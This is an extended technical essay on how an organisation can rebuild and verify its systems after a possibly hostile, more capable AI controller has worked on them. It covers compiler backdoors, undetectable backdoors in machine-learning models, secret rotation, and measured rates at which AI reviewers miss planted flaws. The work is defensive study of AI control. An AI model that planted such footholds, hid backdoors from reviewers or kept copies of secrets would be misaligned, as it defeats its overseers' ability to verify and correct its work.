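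For a machine with 16 such parts and 32-bit memory words, the chance that malicious software survives one run is below one in eight million. Running the test twice lowers it to below one in 70 trillion. These odds hold however sophisticated the software is, which is valuable when the controller is more capable than the host.

But they come from a proof about a model, and Gligor and Woo measured only how fast the calculation runs. It took about 700 seconds on a small computer with 512 megabytes of memory. At that speed, a server with 64 gigabytes would need about a day, although its processor would be faster.

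Six years later, *TrustCheckpoints* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) presented the first working system based on this theory. In it, an inexpensive circuit board returns to a saved state and then proves that it has done so. The test scans 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in about ten seconds. To avoid the scan, malicious software has to keep moving in and out of slower memory, and the delays add up. The system almost always detected even a single malicious instruction and raised few false alarms.

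In practice, the test also depends on conditions that the theory leaves out. The owner has to measure the board's normal timing while the board is known to be clean, fix its clock speed, and trust or disable every part that can access memory on its own. The utility would have to take the timing measurements before the visit. The method is also hard to extend to graphics processors. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use timing to test whether data is in a graphics processor's own memory, but they offer the results as rough indicators rather than proof.

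No one has yet demonstrated the full method on an ordinary server. For now, the utility would do better to remove the server's disks and rewrite its firmware chips with separate equipment, so that the erasure doesn't depend on the server's own software.

### The order of a rebuild

Each layer of software can alter the layers that load after it, so the utility should rebuild from the bottom up:

1. **Firmware.** Staff restore the firmware of the motherboard, the disks and the plug-in cards, or replace the parts.
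2. **Operating system.** They install it from a copy made before the visit, after checking the supplier's signature on a clean machine.
3. **Build tools.** The compiler and related programs go on the separate machine that builds the utility's software. If the controller could reach that machine, it needs steps 1 and 2 as well.
4. **Applications.** The build machine compiles the approved scheduling code, and staff copy the result to the server.
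5. **Data.** Demand records, tank readings and settings come last, once the programs that read them are clean.

If staff reinstall the operating system before replacing the firmware, altered firmware could change the operating system again at the next start-up.

The main US guidance on the first step is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), Special Publication 800-193 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tells manufacturers and buyers of computers how to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover a good copy. NIST still listed the 2018 edition in February 2026, and newer work such as OpenPRoT's open specification, *Firmware Resiliency*, builds on it.

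Manufacturers have to build these functions into the hardware, so the utility should ask about them when it buys a server. Without a protected recovery function, altered firmware may control the process meant to replace it.

### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

The build tools need special care because of an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler translates the source code that people write into a program that a computer can run, and most compilers are themselves programs that an earlier version compiled. Thompson's attack uses this:

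1. The attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that handles logins.
2. The attacker also makes it add both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker removes every trace from the source code and leaves the altered compiler in place.

Anyone who now reads the source code will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from that clean source doesn't remove the backdoor, because the altered compiler puts it back. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) reports that Thompson tried this on a real victim and could log in with full rights and no password. The victim did not notice even when inspecting the compiled programs, because the compiler had also tampered with the inspection tool.

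A controller that could change the utility's compiler could make it add a backdoor to the scheduling program. Engineers could then approve every line of the source code, compile it themselves and still install the backdoor.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found a way to detect the attack. Suppose the utility has a suspect compiler *A*, the source code *s* from which *A* supposedly came, and an independent compiler *T*. In the simplest case, where *A* should be able to reproduce itself from *s*, the check has four steps:

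1. Compile *s* with *A*, and check that the result is identical to *A*. If it isn't, the process is not repeatable enough for the test.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*. Its bytes will probably differ from those of *A*, because *T* translates in its own way, but *B* should do what *s* describes.
3. Compile *s* with *B* to get *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is unaltered, *A* and *B* are two translations of the same source and should produce the same output from the same input, so *C* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor and *T* did not add it to *B*, *C* will lack the backdoor and differ from *A*. An altered *A* passes step 1 because it reproduces its own backdoor, so the test depends on *T*.

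*T* can be slow, old and full of unrelated faults, as long as it compiles *s* correctly and contains no backdoor that affects this test. Wheeler gives a formal proof and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler in everyday use. The utility could choose *T* after the controller has left, from a disc that predates the visit, so that the controller could not have prepared for it.

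In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, Gadi Evron (2009) objected that the same problem recurs at every level, until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can include the other components involved in the work. The utility could run *T* on a different operating system and a different make of processor, which would also test whether the operating system or processor had interfered. It would still have to assume that the two set-ups don't share a backdoor.

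### Reproducible builds

Wheeler's comparison works only if the same source always gives the same program. In a reproducible build, anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical copy. Independent groups can then rebuild a published program and confirm that it came from the published source. If the supplier had added something while compiling, their copy would not match the published one.

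Reproducible builds are now common in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Levsen (2026) reports in *reproduce.debian.net* that 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in the next release could be rebuilt exactly, compared with 95.6% in the current one. The figure was only 82.7% for the current release's security updates. The most common causes of failure are embedded dates and folder names.

In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now holds back new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that there will be exceptions. Older packages that were already not reproducible can stay for now.

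Levsen shows one computer on which 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. If the utility's server were similar, engineers could remove any of those 60 that it doesn't need and compile the others on the clean machine. For the 2,208 reproducible packages, they could rely on independent rebuilders instead of Debian's own build machines.

A matching rebuild doesn't rule out Thompson's attack, because everyone who used the same altered compiler would get the same altered program. It also doesn't show that the source code is safe.

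### Where rebuilding fails

A backup is safe to rebuild from only if the utility made it before admitting the controller and the controller could not alter it afterwards. Suppose the utility backs up the server every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If staff discover an extra account six weeks after the visit, every remaining backup will contain it. The utility should therefore keep at least one copy from before the visit on a disconnected disk. If the same controller has visited before, that copy should date from before its first visit.

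But an old backup lacks the data recorded since it was made, and adding that data may bring the foothold back. Besides tank levels, the sensor database contains user accounts and possibly small programs that run whenever a new reading arrives. Restoring the whole database would restore these too. Engineers should instead extract the readings as plain values and load them into a new database that accepts only a time, a tank number and a level the tank can hold.

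Copying the whole file could even bring back records that someone has deleted. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested this with 35 secrets planted in an AI agent's memory. After an ordinary deletion, all 35 were still in unused parts of the database file. Encrypting the records and destroying the keys removed those copies, but summaries that the AI model had written still revealed 14 of the secrets verbatim. A planted instruction might also survive in a summary, and free text is much harder to restrict than tank levels.

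Some hardware is difficult to clear. NIST points out that almost all electronic devices contain firmware, often permanently installed. Firmware that nobody can change is no danger here, because the controller could not have changed it either. But if the controller found a way to alter a part that the utility cannot reliably restore, the utility has to replace that part, as Barracuda's customers did.

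Solid-state disks are also hard to erase by overwriting, because their firmware decides where to put new data. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) cites estimates that overwriting may leave between 4% and 75% of the old data intact. The server would not normally load the leftover data, but altered disk firmware could bring it back. New disks are cheap enough that the utility can replace the old ones rather than take this risk.

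Rebuilding from an old copy also undoes the repair, so the utility has to reapply the changes in its manifest. Reapplying them would bring back any harmful change the engineers had approved.

### What rebuilding costs at the utility

A rebuild costs more than an inspection but should miss fewer footholds. Let *C* be the extra cost of rebuilding, *q* the chance that there is a foothold and *H* the harm it would do. If an inspection misses a fraction *m*₁ of footholds and a rebuild misses a fraction *m*₂, rebuilding is worth the extra cost when

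*C* < *q* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *H*.

Suppose, for example, that rebuilding the scheduling server takes 20 more hours of staff time than inspecting it, at $100 an hour. Rebuilding also keeps the pumps on fixed running times for longer, which adds $3,000 to the electricity bill, so *C* is $5,000. Suppose also that an inspection would miss half of all footholds and a rebuild would miss one in ten. If a foothold on this server would do $2 million of harm (*H*), rebuilding is worthwhile once *q* is above 0.6%, or about one visit in 160. For a cloud account that holds only old demand data, *H* might be $20,000. With the other figures unchanged, *q* would have to be above 62% to justify rebuilding, so an inspection is enough.

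The two miss rates are the least certain figures. If a very capable controller hid its foothold, *m*₁ could be close to one. A rebuild doesn't depend on finding the foothold, so *m*₂ should rise less, making rebuilding worthwhile at a lower *q*. But *m*₂ would rise too if the controller had hidden the foothold in the approved repair or in the data.

Preparation can reduce *C*. If the utility keeps a spare server that the controller never reaches, staff can set it up with the approved code, put it into service that evening, and then examine the old server without delaying the pumps. The engineers still have to review the repair and the restored data, but not the rest of the files on the old server.

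## Secrets and data the controller takes away

Rebuilding the server removes what the controller left there, but the controller may still have information it read. In six hours of repair work, it could have read passwords in the settings files, a map of the network and the water use of every household. The utility's logs may show which files it opened, but they cannot show whether it still has the contents.

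### Why no test can prove a deletion

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares the problem of proving that data has been given up to returning a locked safe. A keeper who never had the key can prove they have given up the contents by handing the safe back. Returning a digital file does not prove this, because the keeper can retain an identical copy.

Suppose one controller erases the utility's passwords, and another does the same after copying them to a disk the utility doesn't know about. Both give the same answers to every question and sign the same certificate, so the second passes any test that the first passes. A proof of secure erasure would not help, because the controller runs in another company's data centre, where the utility cannot isolate it and does not know how much memory it has.

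Victims of data theft face the same uncertainty about whether copies remain. In May 2026 Instructure, which owns the online learning system Canvas, reached an agreement with hackers who had stolen student data. The hackers returned the data and supplied "shred logs" as evidence that they had destroyed their copies, but Instructure acknowledged that it could not be sure the data was gone (Education Week, 2026). According to the UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, the ransomware group LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid.

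A company that runs AI controllers has more to lose from a false promise than a criminal gang does, and contract penalties give it another reason to delete what it agreed to. Its promise is worth having, but the utility has to trust that the company is honest and can find every copy.

### Making the copies useless

The utility can instead make some of the copied information useless by rotating keys and passwords, which means replacing each one and making every system refuse the old one. The order of rotation matters because one secret often gives access to others. For example, an administrator's password may open the store where the utility keeps all its other passwords.

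If the holder of secret *a* can read or replace secret *b*, staff have to replace *a* first. Otherwise the controller can use the old *a* to read or replace the new *b*. Sometimes these dependencies form a loop. For instance, the password store might send its reset links by email, while the email password is in the store. No order is safe in that case, so the utility has to disable both old secrets before it creates either new one.

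A failure of this kind may have contributed to an attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. After an intrusion in late February 2026, the company replaced its credentials, but not all at the same time. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* describes this gap as a possible cause of the attack, because for a few days the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to software that steals credentials. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) lists the company's responses, which include replacing credentials again across all environments and moving away from long-lived tokens.

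Some secrets also survive an ordinary password change. In networks that use Microsoft's Active Directory, an account called krbtgt holds the key that protects everyone's login tickets. Active Directory keeps the previous key as well as the current one, so a copied key can still work after one reset. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells defenders to reset the key twice, waiting for the first reset to finish before starting the second. Even for employees who log in with a smartcard, the system stores a hash that an intruder can use in place of a password. CISA says organisations should refresh these hashes regularly.

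### The rotation order at the utility

CISA told agencies that if they could not confirm all their credential activity was harmless, they should assume the most powerful credentials on the affected server had been compromised. The utility should likewise replace every secret the controller could have read, even if the logs do not show that it did.

Staff replace the secrets after the rebuild, while the network is still disconnected from the internet:

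| Order | What staff replace | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrators' passwords, and the secrets from which their phones calculate login codes | An administrator can read or reset almost everything below |
| 2 | The password store's master key and the key that protects login tickets | Anyone with the old ones could read or forge credentials that staff create later |
| 3 | Keys for remote access and passwords for network equipment | They could let the controller back onto the network that carries the remaining secrets |
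| 4 | Passwords that programs use for the sensor database, the cloud account and the backups | Staff can now store and distribute these safely |
| 5 | The key that signs commands to the pumps | Staff seal it in the rebuilt server's security chip just before the pumps return to automatic control |

If any of these secrets form a loop, staff disable the old ones together before starting the list.

Staff then try each old secret to check that it fails. This check is easy to forget with signing keys, but if the pumps accept the new key and still have the old one on their list, the controller can still sign commands. CISA also advises watching for failed logins after the change. Most will come from programs that nobody remembered to update, but an outside attempt with an old password would suggest that somebody kept a copy.

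If staff cannot change a pump control unit's built-in password, the utility can replace the unit or put it behind a gateway that accepts only signed commands.

Rotating secrets protects only what comes later. If the controller copied an encrypted backup and its key, a new key will protect the next backup, but the controller can still read the old one.

### Letting the controller use a key it cannot read

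The utility would have less to replace if the controller never saw the secrets. A hardware security module stores a key and is designed never to release it. A program sends the module a message and receives a signature, or sends an encrypted record and receives the decrypted contents. The utility can route the controller's requests through a forwarder that it can shut off. When the forwarder closes at six, the controller keeps the signatures and decrypted records it has already received but cannot get more.

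Those answers can still do harm. At five o'clock the controller could ask for a signature on a command to stop every pump next March, then keep the signed command until then. The utility should put an expiry time in every signed command and have the pumps check it. The forwarder should also refuse any type of command that the repair does not require.

The controller keeps any decrypted records it has read, but it can read only those it sends to the device for decryption. A copied key would let it read every record encrypted with that key, including future ones. If the utility limited decryption to ten records a minute, a six-hour intervention could expose at most 3,600 records. A log the controller could not access would show which records were exposed.

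### What the utility cannot rotate

Hackers stole data from Berlin's government network in August 2026, and the city refused to pay a ransom. *Berlin says it won’t pay ransom after hackers steal government data* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the ransomware group Rhysida claimed to have passwords, telephone numbers, classified information and 46,500 contracts. The authorities had not verified this claim. Rhysida later published data that reportedly included information about state employees and highly sensitive emergency plans, according to *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand* (Coker, 2026). A government can change its passwords in days, but new emergency plans take much longer, and it cannot change the facts about its employees.

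The water utility could make a copied network map less accurate by changing its computers' network addresses and moving some services, but its pumping stations would stay where they are. Knowledge of a weakness loses its value once engineers fix it. The grant should therefore require the controller to report every weakness it notices, although a hostile controller would leave out the most useful ones.

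Staff habits are harder to change. If the controller learned that a certain manager approves urgent requests by phone, someone with that knowledge could impersonate a colleague. Requiring staff to call back on a known number would help.

The utility cannot make personal data secret again after sharing it, so it has to limit what it shares before the visit. Household meter readings, for example, can show when a home is empty. To test a pump schedule, the controller needs only the total demand in each district, so the utility can add up the household readings first and hand over just the totals.

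### Certified deletion with quantum states

The argument against proofs of deletion assumes that the keeper can copy the information. Quantum information is an exception, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this to design a form of encryption that lets the recipient prove it has given up any chance of reading a message.

Their scheme can use photons, or particles of light. A photon can carry a bit in either of two ways, which physicists call bases. Measuring it in the basis that the sender used gives the bit. Measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit. If the utility were the sender and the controller the recipient, a simplified version would run as follows:

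1. The utility prepares a long row of photons, choosing a bit and a basis at random for each, and keeps a record of its choices.
2. It uses the bits in the first basis to scramble the message. The photons in the second basis serve only as a check. The controller receives all the photons and the scrambled message, but not the record.
3. To delete the message, the controller measures every photon in the second basis and sends back the results.
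4. The utility compares the results for the check photons with its record. If they match, it accepts the deletion.

The controller cannot tell the check photons from the others, so it cannot measure only the checks and save the rest. Suppose it holds back 100 photons and guesses their results. If half of all the photons are checks, each guess has a one in four chance of being wrong on a check photon. The chance that all 100 guesses go undetected is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion.

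A recipient who held back one or two photons would often succeed. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) describes a similar protocol and shows that it is vulnerable to attacks on only a few bits. Broadbent and Islam deal with this by combining many bits through a hash function, so that knowing a few of them doesn't help the recipient learn the message. Their proof covers every strategy that quantum physics allows and sets no limit on the recipient's computing power. After a successful deletion, the message stays hidden even if the recipient later gets the record.

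But the recipient must not have the record before it deletes the message. A recipient with both the record and the photons could read the message without disturbing the photons, then produce a valid certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) raises the same objection to later versions that use public keys. Certified deletion therefore suits data that the controller stores without reading, such as a sealed emergency plan, but not a password that the controller used during the repair.

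Some later schemes rely on mathematical problems that a very capable controller might one day solve. *Everlasting* security limits this risk. As *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains, if the problem is still unsolved at the time of deletion, unlimited computing power afterwards will not reveal the message.

### Lending a key and getting it back

Ananth, Poremba and Vaikuntanathan (2023), in *Revocable Cryptography from Learning with Errors*, consider a key that the recipient does use. In their example, an employee going on holiday lends a decryption key to a colleague. The colleague could copy an ordinary key, so the employee lends a quantum state that works as a key. The colleague uses it to decrypt messages and later returns it. In another version, the colleague destroys the state by measuring it in a prescribed way and sends the result as ordinary text.

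The key's design explains why a successful return shows that the colleague can no longer decrypt. The encryption uses a public equation with a huge number of "short" solutions, meaning solutions made of small numbers, and any one of them would work as a decryption key. The quantum state is a superposition, or combination, of all of them. If the colleague measures the state to write down one solution, it collapses to that solution and will almost certainly fail the owner's check.

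Suppose a colleague could pass the check and still decrypt. Measuring the returned state would give one short solution, and whatever the colleague had kept would yield a different one. Subtracting one from the other would give a short solution to the same equation with zero on the right-hand side. Cryptographers believe that even a quantum computer can't feasibly find such a solution, so they expect that no colleague could both pass the check and decrypt.

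The proof assumes that a problem called learning with errors is hard even for a quantum computer with an unusually long running time. The problem is to recover hidden numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The proof also covers only borrowers who pass the check almost every time. For those who pass less often, Ananth and colleagues rely on an unproved conjecture.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on problems that are related to learning with errors but have extra algebraic structure. A group of cryptographers' report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured problems, which include ordinary learning with errors. Newer key-leasing schemes don't depend on this one problem. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) cites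 a proof that key leasing can be built from public-key encryption that meets a standard security definition and almost always decrypts correctly.

The borrower of a leased key can still retain the messages it has read after returning the key. Leasing would therefore protect the utility about as well as a hardware security module. The advantage of leasing would be that the controller could decrypt messages in places that cannot contact the module, such as a pumping station with no network connection.

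### How close the quantum methods are to use

The utility could not use either method in 2026. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory demonstration of certified deletion. In the simplest version, 0.96% of the measurements were wrong, well below the 11% the protocol can tolerate. But the experiment had no quantum memory, so the recipient had to choose between reading and deleting as each photon arrived.

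An invited controller would have to store the photons for hours. In *Practical quantum tokens*, Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues (2026) call quantum memory a "key and unsolved challenge". The record for preserving a quantum state is 18 hours, in a material containing rare-earth elements. That is longer than the utility's six-hour visit, but a working system would also have to store many states and return each one accurately.

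Leasing a key is further from practical use, because the borrower needs a quantum computer to decrypt with it. Errors are also a serious problem. *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026) presents the first leasing scheme for public-key encryption that tolerates them. In its worked example, the owner can confirm a deletion when up to about 2% of the key's parts are damaged. However, the scheme encrypts only one bit at a time, so longer messages need longer keys.

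Xu and Takeuchi also show why tolerating errors can be dangerous. Suppose a key has many parts, each able to decrypt its own copy of a one-bit message. If the owner overlooks even one wrong answer, the borrower can keep one part, guess the answer for it, and go on reading every new message. Their scheme avoids this by using an error-correcting code to spread the message across the parts, so one part is not enough to read it.

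*The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (2026) describes a general way for someone with only an ordinary computer to check that a quantum key has been returned. The utility may eventually be able to do this check without a quantum computer, though the controller would still need one.

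## Whether a weaker host can check a stronger controller

After the host rebuilds its systems and changes its passwords, the approved repair is still in place. The AI that wrote it may understand software far better than the engineers who have to approve it.

Pessimists argue that a weaker host cannot check such work. No program can decide in general whether another program is harmful, and a capable controller could use cryptography to make a foothold as hard to find as a secret key. If the utility asked other AI systems for help, it would have to trust them too.

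### Why no general detector exists

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and harmless ones. Suppose someone has such a detector, *D*. An opponent can then write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P*'s own code and does the opposite of what *D* predicts:

- If *D* answers "virus", *P* stops without doing anything.
- If *D* answers "harmless", *P* copies itself into other programs.

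Either way, *D* is wrong about *P*. The same argument shows that no perfect detector of backdoors can exist. Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general theorem in 1951, which says that for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

Both results concern a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A host can instead use a checker that rejects every program it cannot confirm as harmless. This keeps out every foothold but also rejects some good programs. The host can also limit the kinds of programs it accepts. If a program has no loops and takes ten yes-or-no inputs, an engineer can test it completely in 1,024 runs.

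The results would also apply if the engineers were as capable as the controller, which cannot decide such questions for all programs either. A difference in ability matters more when finding the foothold is possible in principle but takes far more skill or computing power than the host has.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into groups. In their example, a bank orders a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could build in a backdoor, then charge applicants for advice on changing a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

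They define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key along with it. The second uses the key to turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that the classifier puts in the opposite group. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

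If the client sees only the model's outputs, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. This has been proved assuming only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The trainer adds a digital signature check to the model, which reverses the model's answer when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently, so further testing does not help. A client who can look inside the model might still notice the signature check.

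For a client who sees the whole model, including its weights and training data, the proof covers much simpler networks. One kind classifies *x* by the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and then fits only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification.

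The theorem is that no efficient test can distinguish the two classifiers if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. That assumption looks safer than it did in 2022. According to CIRG, some of Anthropic's November findings strengthened the theory behind cryptography based on unstructured lattices, the kind involved here.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in the theorem. People without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor's, so the key gives its holder no special power.

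The paper's construction does give the key holder an advantage, and it applies to deep networks. The first layer must compress *n* input numbers to *m* using fixed random weights, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. With the key, the trainer can change any input greatly while barely changing the output. The honest and backdoored models differ statistically by only about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring smaller factors. If *n* were 100 times *m*, even a tester with unlimited computing power would correctly guess which model it had only about 55% of the time.

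Honestly trained models of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The dishonest trainer knows one pair because it chose the random weights to create it. Inspecting the model therefore won't reveal much, since honest and dishonest trainers differ mostly in what they know.

The host can deal with this by choosing the random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer also prove it ran the agreed procedure with those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, and the method does not help a host that also relies on the trainer to decide how to train the model.

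A controller could also alter a model the host already has. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies this case, but with a looser standard of undetectability. The altered classifier has to resemble some collection of harmless classifiers, but not necessarily those that ordinary training would produce.

### When a backdoor can be defended against

A host may not have to find a backdoor in advance if it can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

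1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but differs from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

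With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to *ε* × VC, as long as this product is small. VC is a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender takes small samples of the suspect function's answers, uses each sample to predict the answer on the input in question, and takes the majority prediction. Most samples miss the few inputs where the attacker changed the answer, so the majority prediction is usually the original answer.

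When computing power is limited, a class of functions has an efficient defence if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can represent any program of limited size and running time. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as well as a form of obfuscation that makes two programs with the same behaviour indistinguishable.

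Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, are much easier to defend. If a backdoor affects almost no inputs, singling out its trigger takes many tests. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million takes a path of 30 tests or more. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes an unusually long path, and this requires running the tree only once. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

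An invited controller may not be bound by the rules of this game, because it could choose its own trigger. Christiano and colleagues draw the trigger at random because otherwise the attacker could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Their positive results would therefore not cover a controller that built its backdoor around one carefully chosen tank reading. They consider functions that can be defended but not learned a promising area, and leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits only a few layers deep.

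A more recent result favours the defender when the attacker can affect a model only through the labels on its training examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if training on such examples installs a trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

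Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this. As a learnable rule became easier for the attacker to install, it also became easier for the defender to reconstruct. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance. But a defender who has never seen the trigger has no labelled examples of it. The argument also does not cover a controller that changes the model's weights directly or chooses the random numbers.

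### Checks that do not require understanding

The optimistic argument is that the host does not need to match the controller's skill. The host can compare a file with the reference state without knowing what the file does, and greater capability does not help the controller unless it can break the hash function or interfere with the comparison. The engineers then have to judge only the approved differences, perhaps three files out of many thousands.

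For those files, the utility can make the controller do the hard part. Many problems are difficult to solve but easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to software under the name proof-carrying code:

1. The host writes down a safety rule and gives it to whoever supplies the program.
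2. The supplier writes the program and a formal proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. The host's checker works out from the program exactly what needs proving.
4. The checker goes through the proof one step at a time, and rejects the program if any step is invalid.

The checker can be short enough for engineers to read, and it doesn't matter how the controller found the proof or what its intentions were. General proof checkers such as Lean similarly rely on a small core program that must accept every step. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the host doesn't need a method that works on every program. If the controller cannot prove its program safe, the utility does not install it.

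A proof covers only the rule the host wrote. For the pumps, the rule might be that no more than three run at once, whatever the sensors report. Trying to prove this rule would have exposed the repair that deleted the check on demand readings, if a false reading could then start a fourth pump. The proof would not cover whether the program copies its settings to a stranger. The assumptions behind a proof also need checking, as the flaw in verified versions of seL4 showed.

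The utility can also ask for a pump schedule, which is simpler than a program. With four pumps and a day divided into half-hours, the schedule is a table of 192 entries, each either "on" or "off". The utility's own software reads the table and enforces the limits on the pumps. The table cannot open a network connection or respond to a secret trigger. It could still hide a message for someone who knows the code, or be a bad schedule, but staff can simulate the whole day before using it. If the schedule has to respond to tank levels, the controller could supply a decision tree with 50 endpoints, few enough for an engineer to read them all.

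The utility can refuse whatever remains. This keeps out even a foothold that nobody could have found, but it fails if the controller can persuade the engineers to make an exception.

Pessimists can reply that this only moves the difficulty to writing the rule, because a much more capable controller may think of harms that the engineers didn't think to forbid. The objection is fair for any rule meant to define a good schedule, but weaker for rules the engineers understand completely, such as a limit of three pumps. A weaker host can therefore enforce limits it knows it wants, but it can't expect a proof to show that the controller's judgement was sound.

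### How often reviewers find planted flaws

Some repairs will need ordinary code, and the utility depends on review for those. Several groups have measured how well automated reviewers find planted flaws.

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to hide a memory error in real maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries. Each attacking agent also had to supply an input that triggered the error. Other AI agents then reviewed the changes and repaired any flaws they found. To decide each contest, the researchers ran the triggering input on the reviewed code.

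Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, tested Lily, a tool that compares a program's behaviour before and after a change. Lily runs the new version on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if the new version responds to an input with an unusual combination of requests that the old version did not make for the same input.

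Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports tests in which AI agents searched compiled server programs of about 40 megabytes for planted backdoors, without the source code. To succeed, an agent had to say where the backdoor was. Quesma designed the tests with Michał Kowalczyk, who is known for finding malicious code in Polish trains.

| Test | What the reviewers examined | Share found | False alarms |
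|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,088 flaws in source code | 85% for Claude Sonnet 5, 88% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91% for GPT-6-Sol | Not measured |
| Kokkonis and colleagues, single changes | 13 with a backdoor, 432 safe | 90% | 0.2% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues, whole releases | 50 with a backdoor, 50 safe | 83% | 4.3% |
| Quesma | Backdoors in compiled server programs | 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% for GPT-5.2 Codex | 17% for Gemini, none for GPT-5.2 Codex |

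The CyberDual averages combine tasks with very different miss rates. When the attacker made one change for an assigned task, Sonnet 5 missed 2% of the flaws. When the attacker could spread a flaw through a history of 50 to 199 real changes, Sonnet 5 missed 24%, Opus 4.8 missed 17% and GPT-6-Sol missed 19%. A six-hour repair could easily resemble the second case.

The amount of unrelated material caused some of the difficulty. Sonnet 5 caught 80% of the same 143 attacks when it was given the full history, and 90% when it was given only the altered changes and those that depended on them. The pause in updates that prevents false alarms in the boot record would also help here, because reviewers would see little besides the controller's work.

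The utility also shouldn't rely much on its existing tests. Reviewers ran the project's own tests more often in reviews that missed a flaw than in reviews that caught one, and in most of those cases the tests passed. Reviewers did better when they wrote new test inputs. In 38% of the long-history attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, it had never displayed any of the lines the attacker planted. The utility should therefore check that a reviewer has read every changed line.

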